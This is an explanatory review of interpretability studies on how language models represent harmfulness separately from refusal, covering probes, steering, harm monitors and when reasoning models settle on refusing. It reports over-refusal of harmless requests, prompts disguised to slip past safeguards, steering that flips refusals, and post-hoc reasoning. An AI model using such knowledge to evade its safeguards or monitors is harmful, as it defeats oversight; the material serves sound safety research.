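A typical chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the prompt. The model has access to the whole request at both positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the hidden states at these two positions encode different things.

One study computed the average hidden state for harmful instructions that a model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted, then compared the model's mistakes with these averages. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones, so the hidden states were grouped by harm. At the last prompt token, the same instructions were closer to the accepted harmless ones, so the hidden states were grouped by the model's behaviour. As expected,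 harmless instructions that the model had refused were closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last instruction token and to the refused harmful ones at the last prompt token.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues decided which instructions counted as accepted at the last instruction token by running the models without the template tokens that normally follow the instruction, because models refuse less often without them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this on 18 models and found that most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent replies. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful instructions counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model actually complied with fell from 88 to 10 percent.

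The steering experiments don't depend on those labels in the same way. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and found that adding it to a harmless request makes a model refuse. The refusal direction has the same effect, so they needed a task in which harm and refusal call for different words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

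| What the user wants to make | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction makes the model decline an ordinary request but say "Certainly" here. A vector that only favoured particular opening words could not easily do both, so this is good evidence that the direction represents something about harm. The refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake unchanged, which shows little because that answer was already "No". On the question about the bomb, the model should have kept saying "Certainly" if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful. It switched to "No", so the refusal direction seems to promote negative replies. But replying "No" to a question is different from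 declining to answer it, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction represents declining.

The two directions are also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

This test separates harm from refusal, but it can't show whether the model is judging the request alone or the answer it expects to give. When the model is asked whether a request could cause harm, either a judgment of the request or a representation of dangerous instructions it was ready to write would push its reply towards "Certainly".

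### Requests on which models disagree

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to compare models that refuse different requests. A score read from one model's hidden states should predict that model's refusals better than other models' refusals if it reflects the model's own plan to refuse. If the score reflects only how harmful a request looks, it should predict any model's refusals about equally well.

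Suppose models A and B disagree about four requests, and a score somehow rates each one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Request | Refused by | Score common to both models | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to pick a lock | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Which cleaning products react | A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Insults for a stage villain | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| How to count cards | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

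There are four ways to pair a request that A refused with one that A answered. Under the common score, the refused request scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC for A's refusals is 0.75. B refused the requests that A answered, so each pair is reversed and B's AUROC is 0.25. The two AUROCs always add up to 1 if the models share a score, however good or bad it is. With separate scores, each model's AUROC for its own refusals is 0.75, and the sum is 1.5.

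Mishra and colleagues subtract 1 from this sum, so their disagreement statistic is 0 for a shared score and positive when each model's score follows its own behaviour. In the example, it is 0 for the shared score and 0.5 for the separate scores. Even a large difference in how often the two models refuse cancels out, because it raises one AUROC and lowers the other.

The test covered 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, an American research institute, with up to 32 billion parameters. The test set had 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts, and every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 of them. The score came from Latent Guard, a monitor by Zhao and colleagues. It measures whether a hidden state is more similar to the average for harmful requests the model refused or to the average for harmless requests it answered, and combines the results from all layers.

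The median statistic was 0.04 at the last instruction token (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06) and 0.23 at the last prompt token (0.19 to 0.25). The model's own probability of starting with a typical refusal word scored 0.45. Even this was well below 1, because the first token doesn't fully determine the reply and because Mishra and colleagues labelled refusals by searching for set phrases, which mislabels some replies. They left two models out of the medians because so many of their labels were wrong, one of which often wrote "As an AI" before complying.

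In a second test with a similar result, Mishra and colleagues compared harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, using only pairs that the other models refused equally often. The AUROC for the model's own refusals was 0.59 at the last instruction token, not much better than guessing, and 0.76 at the last prompt token.

Mishra and colleagues also calculated the score separately for each layer at the last prompt token. Up to about 40 percent of the way through the model, this score was as unrelated to the model's own decisions as the score at the last instruction token. A connection began to appear at 40 to 50 percent of the model's depth and was strongest in the last layers. So the refusal plan seems to form mostly at the template tokens, in the second half of the model. They didn't test the tokens between the last instruction token and the last prompt token,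 so the plan may begin to form at one of those.

The result at the last instruction token is less conclusive. As Mishra and colleagues note, their test would count any part of the refusal plan common to all models as a harm judgment. Some overlap is likely, because all of these models learned to refuse many of the same things. The small value there also doesn't rule out an effect of the harm judgment on refusal, because a model's plan could depend heavily on a judgment that other models share and differ from theirs only in how much harm triggers a refusal.

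### How much of the harm judgment is wording?

On ordinary test prompts, harm is easy to detect from words alone. In Mishra and colleagues' study, a classifier based on weighted word counts had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the readings from hidden states reached at least 0.998. These scores are weak evidence of what the models understand, so the researchers also used 2,248 prompts that disguised harmful requests or made harmless ones sound alarming.

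Performance fell sharply on these. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, Latent Guard at the last instruction token had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for word counts. A linear probe did better, at 0.81, but a classifier that used sentence embeddings reached 0.79. (Sentence embeddings are vectors that a separate, much smaller language model computes to represent a text's meaning.) When both used a small neural network instead, their scores were almost identical.

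When harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, the linear probe on hidden states had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the comparable embedding classifier, and it was higher in all 15 models. For other requests, the harm judgment that probes found at the last instruction token was about as good as one a classifier could make from the text. This doesn't mean the judgment is based only on keywords, because sentence embeddings also capture a good deal of meaning.

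The chat model may still anticipate its answer, even though its hidden states predicted harm only as well as a small embedding model did. It has more information than the embedding model about what a full answer would contain, but that information would probably add little on this test set. Each reworded prompt kept the label of the original request, and most of those requests were recognisably harmful or harmless as written. Showing an advantage would require a test set where only the answer reveals the harm.

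The wording of a request can strongly affect whether a model refuses it. One prompt asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused because of the word "murder". Llama-3-8B answered, although Latent Guard flagged the request at its last instruction token. Four synonyms for "happy" could hardly be dangerous, so Gemma's refusal can't have been based on an accurate expectation of the answer.

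### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied how a model turns information about harm into the first words of a refusal. They compared 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their base models. Each layer revises the hidden state first through attention and then through the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The researchers measured what each revision contributed.

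To measure recognition, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only the vector that attention or the MLP adds. To measure refusal, they converted the hidden state h into token scores z, as if it came from the final layer, and compared a set R of words typical of refusals with a set C of words typical of compliance:

RES(h) = log Σ exp(zᵣ) − log Σ exp(z꜀), with r running over R and c over C.

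RES is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the refusal words are than the compliance words. If their total probabilities were 60 and 20 percent, RES would be log 3, or about 1.1. A component's contribution to writing a refusal is the amount by which it raises RES. The researchers scored each component by subtracting its average contribution for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones, so a component that pushed every reply equally towards refusal would score zero.

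In every model, harm was easier to decode from what attention added than from what the MLPs added, especially in early layers. In every chat model, the MLPs contributed more than attention to writing refusals. Chat training increased the MLPs' contribution in all 18 pairs, and the share of it from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 percent. Chat training didn't generally make harm easier to decode, so it seems to teach a model to act on a distinction it could already make. However, *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model, so chat training doesn't create refusal from nothing.

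Weng and colleagues tested the connection by intervening on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each pair, they took what attention added in selected layers on the harmful prompt and inserted it into the run on the harmless one, at the position just before the reply. In Gemma4-12B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14 to 58. When they also restored the original MLP contributions in selected later layers, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 11 to 39 and fell to 14 with the same restoration. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the intervention didn't raise refusals, so the pathway may not be the same in every model.

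In Gemma4-12B, restoring the selected MLPs undid 82 to 87 percent of the effect on RES, but restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also undid 74 to 84 percent. The refusal therefore seems to depend on many late layers together, rather than only on the selected ones.

Mishra and colleagues first detected a refusal plan before the last quarter of the layers. The two results are compatible if a plan forms in the middle layers and later layers convert it into scores for particular words. RES may also miss early stages of a plan, because it treats every hidden state as if the model were about to choose a token.

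These experiments don't show what information was inserted. It came from a harmful prompt, so it could have included the topic, a judgment that the prompt was harmful, or the beginnings of an answer, and any of these might have triggered the later MLPs.

### Can models predict their own refusals?

If a model has information about whether it will refuse, it may be able to report that information. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models (GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests, with two paraphrases each, ranged from safe to clearly harmful.

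Gondil measures success with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it wrongly predicted it would refuse. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Random guessing gives a d′ of 0, while a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent give a d′ of about 3.3.

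Overall, d′ ranged from 2.4 for GPT-5.2 to 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. It fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A d′ of 0.5 corresponds to a hit rate of about 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of refusal can't reliably predict the outcome when the model's behaviour varies.

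High scores on the clear cases are weak evidence that a model can read its own refusal plan, because most of those outcomes can be predicted from the request alone. Gondil reports no comparison with predictions by a different model. Mishra and colleagues' approach would help here too. If models can read their own refusal plans, then on requests where two models behave differently, each should predict its own refusals better than the other's.

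The errors suggest that some of the predictions relied on a harm judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that didn't happen and missed only three that did. Across the study, a model's harm rating for a request was the best predictor of error, although the correlation was weak (0.27). A model that predicted a refusal whenever it judged a request harmful would be wrong each time it answered such a request anyway. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly balanced between the two types, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

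### Could the answer itself trigger a refusal?

A refusal could in principle work like the choice of "an" before "accountant", where a representation of later content affects an earlier word. A model might represent the instructions it was about to give, recognise them as dangerous and begin with "I can't" instead. But the instructions would then never appear, so researchers couldn't check the representation against the text, as they can with "accountant".

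Timing also limits what a refusal can be based on. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a model that doesn't reason in text first has to decide whether to refuse before its first response token. An anticipated answer could affect that decision only if the model had formed it by the last prompt token. A short fact may well be available by then. The probing evidence makes a detailed draft of a long reply unlikely, but the model could still have a rough idea of the contents, such as "steps for making a poison".

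Training probably does little to teach models to work out the answer before refusing an openly harmful request. If the wording already shows that the model should refuse, working out the answer won't improve its first token. Requests that look innocent but have harmful answers would do more to teach this, but they are probably much rarer in safety training.

Some evidence comes from a short, preliminary study of Gemma-2-2b-it, which used three prompts that the model answers but is close to refusing. Researchers calculated which features in layer 5 would most increase activation along the refusal direction in layer 15, then strengthened those features while the model read the prompt. One prompt asked how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory. When the researchers strengthened a feature for infectious disease, the model refused, citing the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen.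 Unlike in the yoga refusal, the reason matched the specific feature they had changed.

A commenter on the study thought another of these features represents a complex process with a dramatically bad outcome, because the texts that activate it seemed to describe medical, legal or social processes in which something goes badly wrong. If so, refusals depend partly on consequences, not just on forbidden topics. But this is one person's reading of one feature, and the researchers hand-picked the three prompts. The features were also active while the model was still reading the request. A request to test a new bacterium suggests a possible bad outcome by itself, so the model could detect the danger without anticipating any part of its reply.

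Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested whether refusals depend on a request's wording or on the consequences of answering it. They wrote 600 requests, each with a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocent and a question whose answer would be risky or harmless. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 65 percent of the harmless questions that had alarming backgrounds and answered 18 percent of the risky ones that had innocent backgrounds. All 12 models tested made both kinds of mistake. The researchers conclude that models rely too much on wording and neglect consequences.

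Their figures support a milder conclusion, that the question affected refusals more than the background did, even though an alarming background caused many mistakes. If Llama answered 18 percent of the risky questions with innocent backgrounds, it refused about 82 percent of them, compared with 65 percent of the harmless questions with alarming backgrounds. The difference is in the same direction for all 12 models, and for Gemma-3-12B the figures are about 31 and 18 percent. The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of an anticipated answer, because the risky and harmless questions have different words, and a harm judgment based on the question alone could produce the same results.

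Some evidence also suggests that models can fail to represent an answer as harmful until they write it. *HARC* (2026) introduces a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response. Readings taken during generation show that a model may represent content as harmful while writing it, even if it hadn't represented the request as harmful. In those cases, the model either hadn't represented the content in advance or had represented it but not as harmful. These cases are unusual, however, because they involve prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards.

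### A direct test

A literature search found no experiment that directly tests whether a refusal depends on the answer the model expects to give. The most direct test would keep the request the same and change only what the model believes the answer to be. Researchers could make two versions of a model that refuses a question, train one to believe a false, harmless answer, and ask both the same question. If the version trained on the harmless answer refused less often, something it had learned about the answer must have affected its refusal.

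That result would be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, further training can change how readily a model refuses in general, so the other version would need the same amount of training on documents that give the true answer. Second, the false answer could make the subject itself seem safer. A model that had learned that a certain poison was a food colouring would probably judge any request mentioning it to be less harmful, even if the model did not anticipate an answer.

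The invented notebook would avoid both problems. Researchers could train both versions on documents that quote the same two verses, one abusive and one about the sea. The first version's documents would put the abusive verse on page 12 and the sea verse on page 40, and the second version's would swap the pages. Both versions would get the same amount of training and associate the notebook with abuse equally. The documents should never describe either verse as offensive or show anyone declining to quote it, since a model could then learn that one page is off limits without recalling the verse on it.

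The researchers would then have to check that each version had learned its facts. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog suggests checking whether the model uses implanted beliefs in related tasks, whether they survive challenges and extended reasoning, and whether the model represents them internally in the same way as real knowledge. Implanted beliefs can also affect things they shouldn't. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model also changed its beliefs about unrelated control statements. An 8-billion-parameter model kept those beliefs more stable but didn't always extend the new fact to related questions. For the notebook, the researchers could ask indirect questions, such as which page mentions waves.

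Finally, they would ask both versions to quote page 12 and page 40, and record how often each refused and how probable a refusal was at the first token. If each version refused to quote whichever page held the abusive verse, the model must have used something it had recalled about the answer before writing any of it. If a version started to quote the abusive verse and then stopped, it had probably detected the problem only after writing part of the verse. If both versions treated the two pages alike, the refusals probably depended on the request, provided that a probe at the last prompt token could identify which verse the model was about to quote. Without that check, the same result could mean that the model had not recalled the verse in time.

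If refusals did vary with the verse, the researchers could look for features at the last prompt token that represent the verse's content, and suppress them. A fall in refusals would show that the anticipated answer mattered, not just a learned association between the page number and risky content in general. Even then, the result would apply only to questions whose wording doesn't reveal what the answer contains. A model can refuse a request for bomb-building instructions without recalling any of them, so most everyday refusals could still rest on the request alone.

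## In models that reason first, is the outcome settled before the reasoning?

When a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, whether it will refuse doesn't have to be settled by the end of the prompt. It could list the steps of a procedure in its reasoning, note that they are dangerous and then decline. Researchers have tested whether the outcome is still open when the reasoning starts, using factual and logical questions and, more recently, requests that a model might refuse. They call the text before the answer a chain of thought, and one sample of it a reasoning trace.

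### Answers that a probe can predict

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the hidden state at the final colon, the last token before the reasoning. To build a probe, they averaged these states over questions the model eventually answered "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it answered "no". They tested the probe on 500 new questions for each of four tasks.

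| Task | Probe AUROC | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by substituting wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1 point | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | None | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9 points | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
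| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 10 points | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

The ranges cover the five models. Cox and colleagues point out that the probes do worst where reasoning helps most, as expected if the models work out those answers while reasoning. But the pattern is loose, since reasoning helped almost as much on sport as on logical deduction, yet the sport probes were much better. The pattern reverses within logical deduction, where Gemma-2-9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the best probe, while Gemma-2-2B gained nothing and had the worst. A weak model that is partly guessing will give different answers on different runs, and no probe on the prompt can predict that variation. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the model works out its answer after the prompt, or only that its answers vary between runs.

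A high AUROC is also ambiguous. One anachronism question describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. A model that represents the clash in dates will almost certainly answer that the sentence is anachronistic, so the probe may be detecting the clash rather than a chosen answer. Cox and colleagues lean towards this view. When they converted the probe directions into tokens, the top ones tended to be general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels.

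Cox and colleagues tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and had the model answer. Most answers stayed the same, which they interpret as evidence that the answer forms before the reasoning. But a model without its reasoning can still attend to the question and work out the answer when it has to respond, so the test shows that the reasoning was unnecessary without showing that the answer already existed. On logical deduction, two of the Qwen models kept all 50 answers even though their probes reached only about 0.7.

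They also had GPT-5 edit each trace to imply the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, this changed more than half of every model's answers, more than on any other task. A model would seldom write such a trace itself, so its answer may be quite predictable in normal use. But the early signal didn't settle the answer, because different text could override it.

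### Steering the answer and the stated reasons

Cox and colleagues then added multiples of the probe direction to the hidden states at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe direction. Adding the probe direction changed more answers than adding the random vectors in every model and task, and the difference was greatest in the two largest models.

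Steering that merely reduces a model to guessing will change half of its yes-or-no answers, so the comparison with random directions is essential. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the same paper, reports that steering changed over 50 percent of answers, which would mean little without that comparison.

The steered models often gave reasons for their new answers. For example, when asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, the model normally answers no. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed. Gemma-2-2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

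The limes example suggests that steering can change an answer without going through the written reasoning. However, the steering was still on when the model wrote its conclusion, so it could have pushed the model towards "no" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching it off before the final answer. Steering also often damaged the reasoning. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, a judge model classified 47 as having invented premises but a valid conclusion, 40 as having true premises but an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having both faults.

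In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, probes were much weaker except on anachronisms, and steering hardly changed the answers on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on what they write. Their steering method may also work poorly here because the model sends each token through only some of its components.

### Early answers in models trained to reason

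In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked answers through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so they used a probe that combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned. How early the probe can predict the answer therefore depends heavily on the question's difficulty. It also depends on model size, since on MMLU-Redux the probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers earlier than those of smaller models trained to imitate it.

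In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe assigned at least 90 percent probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer from start to finish. Steps where the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation were about half as common in these traces as in the others, which suggests that such steps reflect real uncertainty, at least on average. However, Boppana and colleagues found that these steps did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

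A probe's high confidence partway through the reasoning doesn't guarantee the outcome. In one example, the model had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent. Its prediction changed only after the difference between the two versions came up in the model's reasoning.

Deciding whether to use an outside tool is closer to deciding whether to refuse. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that probes could predict this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Much of that predictability could come from the prompt, since the available tools don't match the request in many test cases.

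At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, test set and direction. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task changed none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards using a tool, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

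Steering had a larger effect on Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned first. At the strongest setting on one test set, steering turned 62 percent of decisions not to use a tool into tool calls when the model reasoned, compared with 29 percent when it didn't. If the model decided before reasoning and the reasoning only justified the decision, the two figures should be about the same. The gap suggests that steering changes the decision partly by changing the reasoning text. But a model that reasons also writes more tokens under steering, which could produce the same gap.

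### Refusals that a probe can predict

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied refusals in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly disguised to get past safeguards, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sound harmful. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning and used four classifiers to label the final response as a refusal or not.

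A linear probe on this hidden state predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses, was 76 to 88 percent. When the researchers applied the same method at points throughout the prompt, the signal was weak until near the end. This fits the earlier evidence that a refusal plan, unlike a harm judgment, can be decoded only after the model has processed the whole request.

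As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the word the model wrote as its first reasoning token, and it did little better than chance. So the outcome can't be predicted from the first word alone, but it might be predictable from the prompt, and a classifier trained on the text of the prompts would be a more useful comparison.

The signal faded in the middle of the reasoning and returned at the end, and Esakkiraja and colleagues saw a similar dip for tool use. The models may become less certain while they reason, or the fading may come from how Ri and colleagues measured the signal. They took the distance between the average hidden states for refusals and compliance, relative to the spread within each group. The models write about more varied things in the middle of a trace, so the spread could grow and lower the measure even if the distance stayed the same.

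### What changes after the first fifth of the reasoning?

To see when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt, cut each one off after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. They measured variation among the eight responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse, so it is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average variation was already below 0.2 after the first 20 percent of the reasoning and fell further with more of the reasoning.

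Even with an average below 0.2, some of the shortened traces could be far from settled. If a fifth of them were completely open and the rest completely settled, the average would also be just under 0.2.

The test also appears to make the model answer as soon as its reasoning is cut off. If so, it measures how consistently the model would answer at that point, not whether more reasoning would change the answer. A trace could produce eight refusals when cut at 20 percent and eight compliant responses when cut at 60 percent, and the variation would be zero both times. Some responses must change from refusal to compliance, because in most of the models the overall compliance rate rose as the researchers allowed more reasoning.

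Turning reasoning on also changed some outcomes. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and the majority outcome reversed for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and type of prompt. Reasoning didn't make any model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three of the models complied more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't improve safety decisions. Ri and colleagues present it as evidence that reasoning contributes little to them, but reversing up to 30 percent of outcomes is a substantial effect.

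Three other models labelled each sentence in a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces changed direction at least once, which looks like deliberation. About 74 percent of these swings came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95 of 100 responses sampled just before the swing had the same outcome. Between 71 and 92 percent of swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. Those that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the rate in the direction of the text.

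So most of the visible weighing of reasons in these models has little influence on whether they refuse. But the outcome may still be settled after the reasoning begins, in the first fifth of the trace, which can contain many sentences.

### The same prompt with different reasoning

To test the effect of the reasoning, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled up to five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five responses after each trace. They scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the prompt settled the outcome, a prompt's scores should vary as much after the same trace as across different traces.

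| Model | Standard deviation with only the prompt fixed | Standard deviation with the trace also fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in every model, by about half in the first two. But these averages overstate the effect, because standard deviations from small samples tend to be too low. Suppose five traces produce five responses each, and one of the 25 responses complies by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.40 for the trace with the compliant response and zero for the other four, which averages to 0.08. The standard deviation therefore falls by more than half even though the trace had no effect.

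Individual prompts provide better evidence. One was a request for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to explain identity theft. Of the five reasoning traces for this prompt, three led to refusals in all ten further responses, and two led to full compliance in all ten. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a clean split. All five traces started from the same hidden state at the last prompt token, so the difference must have come from the tokens sampled during the reasoning.

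Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose 32 such prompts for each of two models. After each sentence of a reasoning trace, they resampled the rest of the reasoning and the response. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

The wording of the first sentence could determine whether the model complied. When the identity-theft trace began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the Llama model refused in all 15 runs. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same two openings gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00. In the published examples, openings that mention a person making the request mostly lead to refusals, while those that present the task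 as the model's own often lead to compliance.

Both models learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest they picked up these associations from it. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety rules, which might explain why it settles more gradually. But it is also larger and has a different design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

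These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. If an opening chosen by chance decides the outcome, the reasoning text has a large effect, even though little of the text after the opening needs to be deliberation. Whether an ordinary chat model refuses may similarly depend on the first few words of its response.

### A late drop in the refusal signal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies to harmless ones, then applied it to every token as various models reasoned about harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Models that refused more reliably showed little or no drop.

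Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse while reasoning and that something then suppresses the intention, but their probe can't establish this. Like the refusal direction, it comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it may detect a judgment that the request is harmful rather than a plan to refuse. In that case, the high score during reasoning would mean only that the model still represents the request as harmful. The drop could reflect a shift towards representing the reply it is about to write, with no change of plan.

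This could also explain an apparent conflict with Ri and colleagues, whose probe predicted compliance. They trained it on what each model went on to do, and their data included harmful requests that the model answered. Retraining Yin and colleagues' probe only on harmful requests, to separate those the model refused from those it answered, would show whether the drop still appears.

Their interventions are more informative. They identified attention heads that lower the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, and switched off 3 percent of heads on this basis. The share of harmful requests that led to harmful responses fell below 10 percent. It had been roughly 20 to 40 percent in the two models with published baselines. But switching off a head affects every position, so it could have reduced harmful responses by changing the reasoning text rather than by acting on the final tokens.

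In another experiment, they cut the reasoning short and made the models answer. The drop shrank and the models refused more often, so in these models the reasoning itself contributed to compliance. Ri and colleagues found the same tendency in three of their four models.

### Predictable overall, but open for some prompts

A probe can predict most outcomes before the reasoning even if the reasoning decides some of them. For example, a model might refuse 45 of 100 prompts every time, answer another 45 every time, and refuse the remaining 10 in half of its runs, with the outcome settled only during the reasoning. A probe that separates these three groups will predict the outcome correctly for the first 90 prompts and about half of the last 10, giving it an accuracy of about 95 percent and an AUROC of about 0.995.

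The example would also give values similar to those Yamaguchi and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B. Each of the 10 open prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.05, close to their 0.045. If each trace then fixes its own outcome, the average falls to zero, and theirs fell to 0.003. Ri and colleagues' probes were less accurate than the one in this example. More open prompts could explain the difference, but an imperfect probe would also lower the score.

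The reasoning may matter even for the 90 predictable prompts. Of the 45 that the model always refuses, it might answer 15 if it had to reply at once. It would then be refusing those 15 only because it works out each time, while reasoning, that they are dangerous. A probe trained on final outcomes could learn to recognise these 15 too and correctly predict a refusal before the reasoning began, but only because the reasoning reliably leads to one.

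### Measurements that would separate the accounts

Researchers could start by sampling many complete traces for every prompt and reporting probe results separately for prompts that a model refuses in, say, 20 to 80 percent of runs. For these prompts, they should compare the probe's score with the refusal rate rather than with the outcome of a single run. This would show how many prompts have outcomes that vary between runs, and whether the early hidden state encodes the probability of refusal.

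For the open prompts, they could then compare traces that end in refusal with traces from the same prompt that end in compliance. Because the prompt is the same, a probe that separates the two groups must be using something that arose during the reasoning. They would also resample the rest of the reasoning and the response at each sentence to find where the model commits to an outcome. If the probe separates the groups before the wording hints at the outcome, a hidden decision probably comes before the text that expresses it. If it separates them only after an opening such as "someone is asking me", the text probably came first.

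When the outcome never varies, neither test shows whether the reasoning matters. Researchers could test this by changing the refusal plan and the reasoning text independently. They would steer the hidden states at the end of the prompt towards compliance, leave all later tokens alone, and save the reasoning trace the model writes. They would also save a trace written without steering for the same prompt. Then they would sample responses with each trace placed after both the steered and the unsteered prompt, which gives four combinations.

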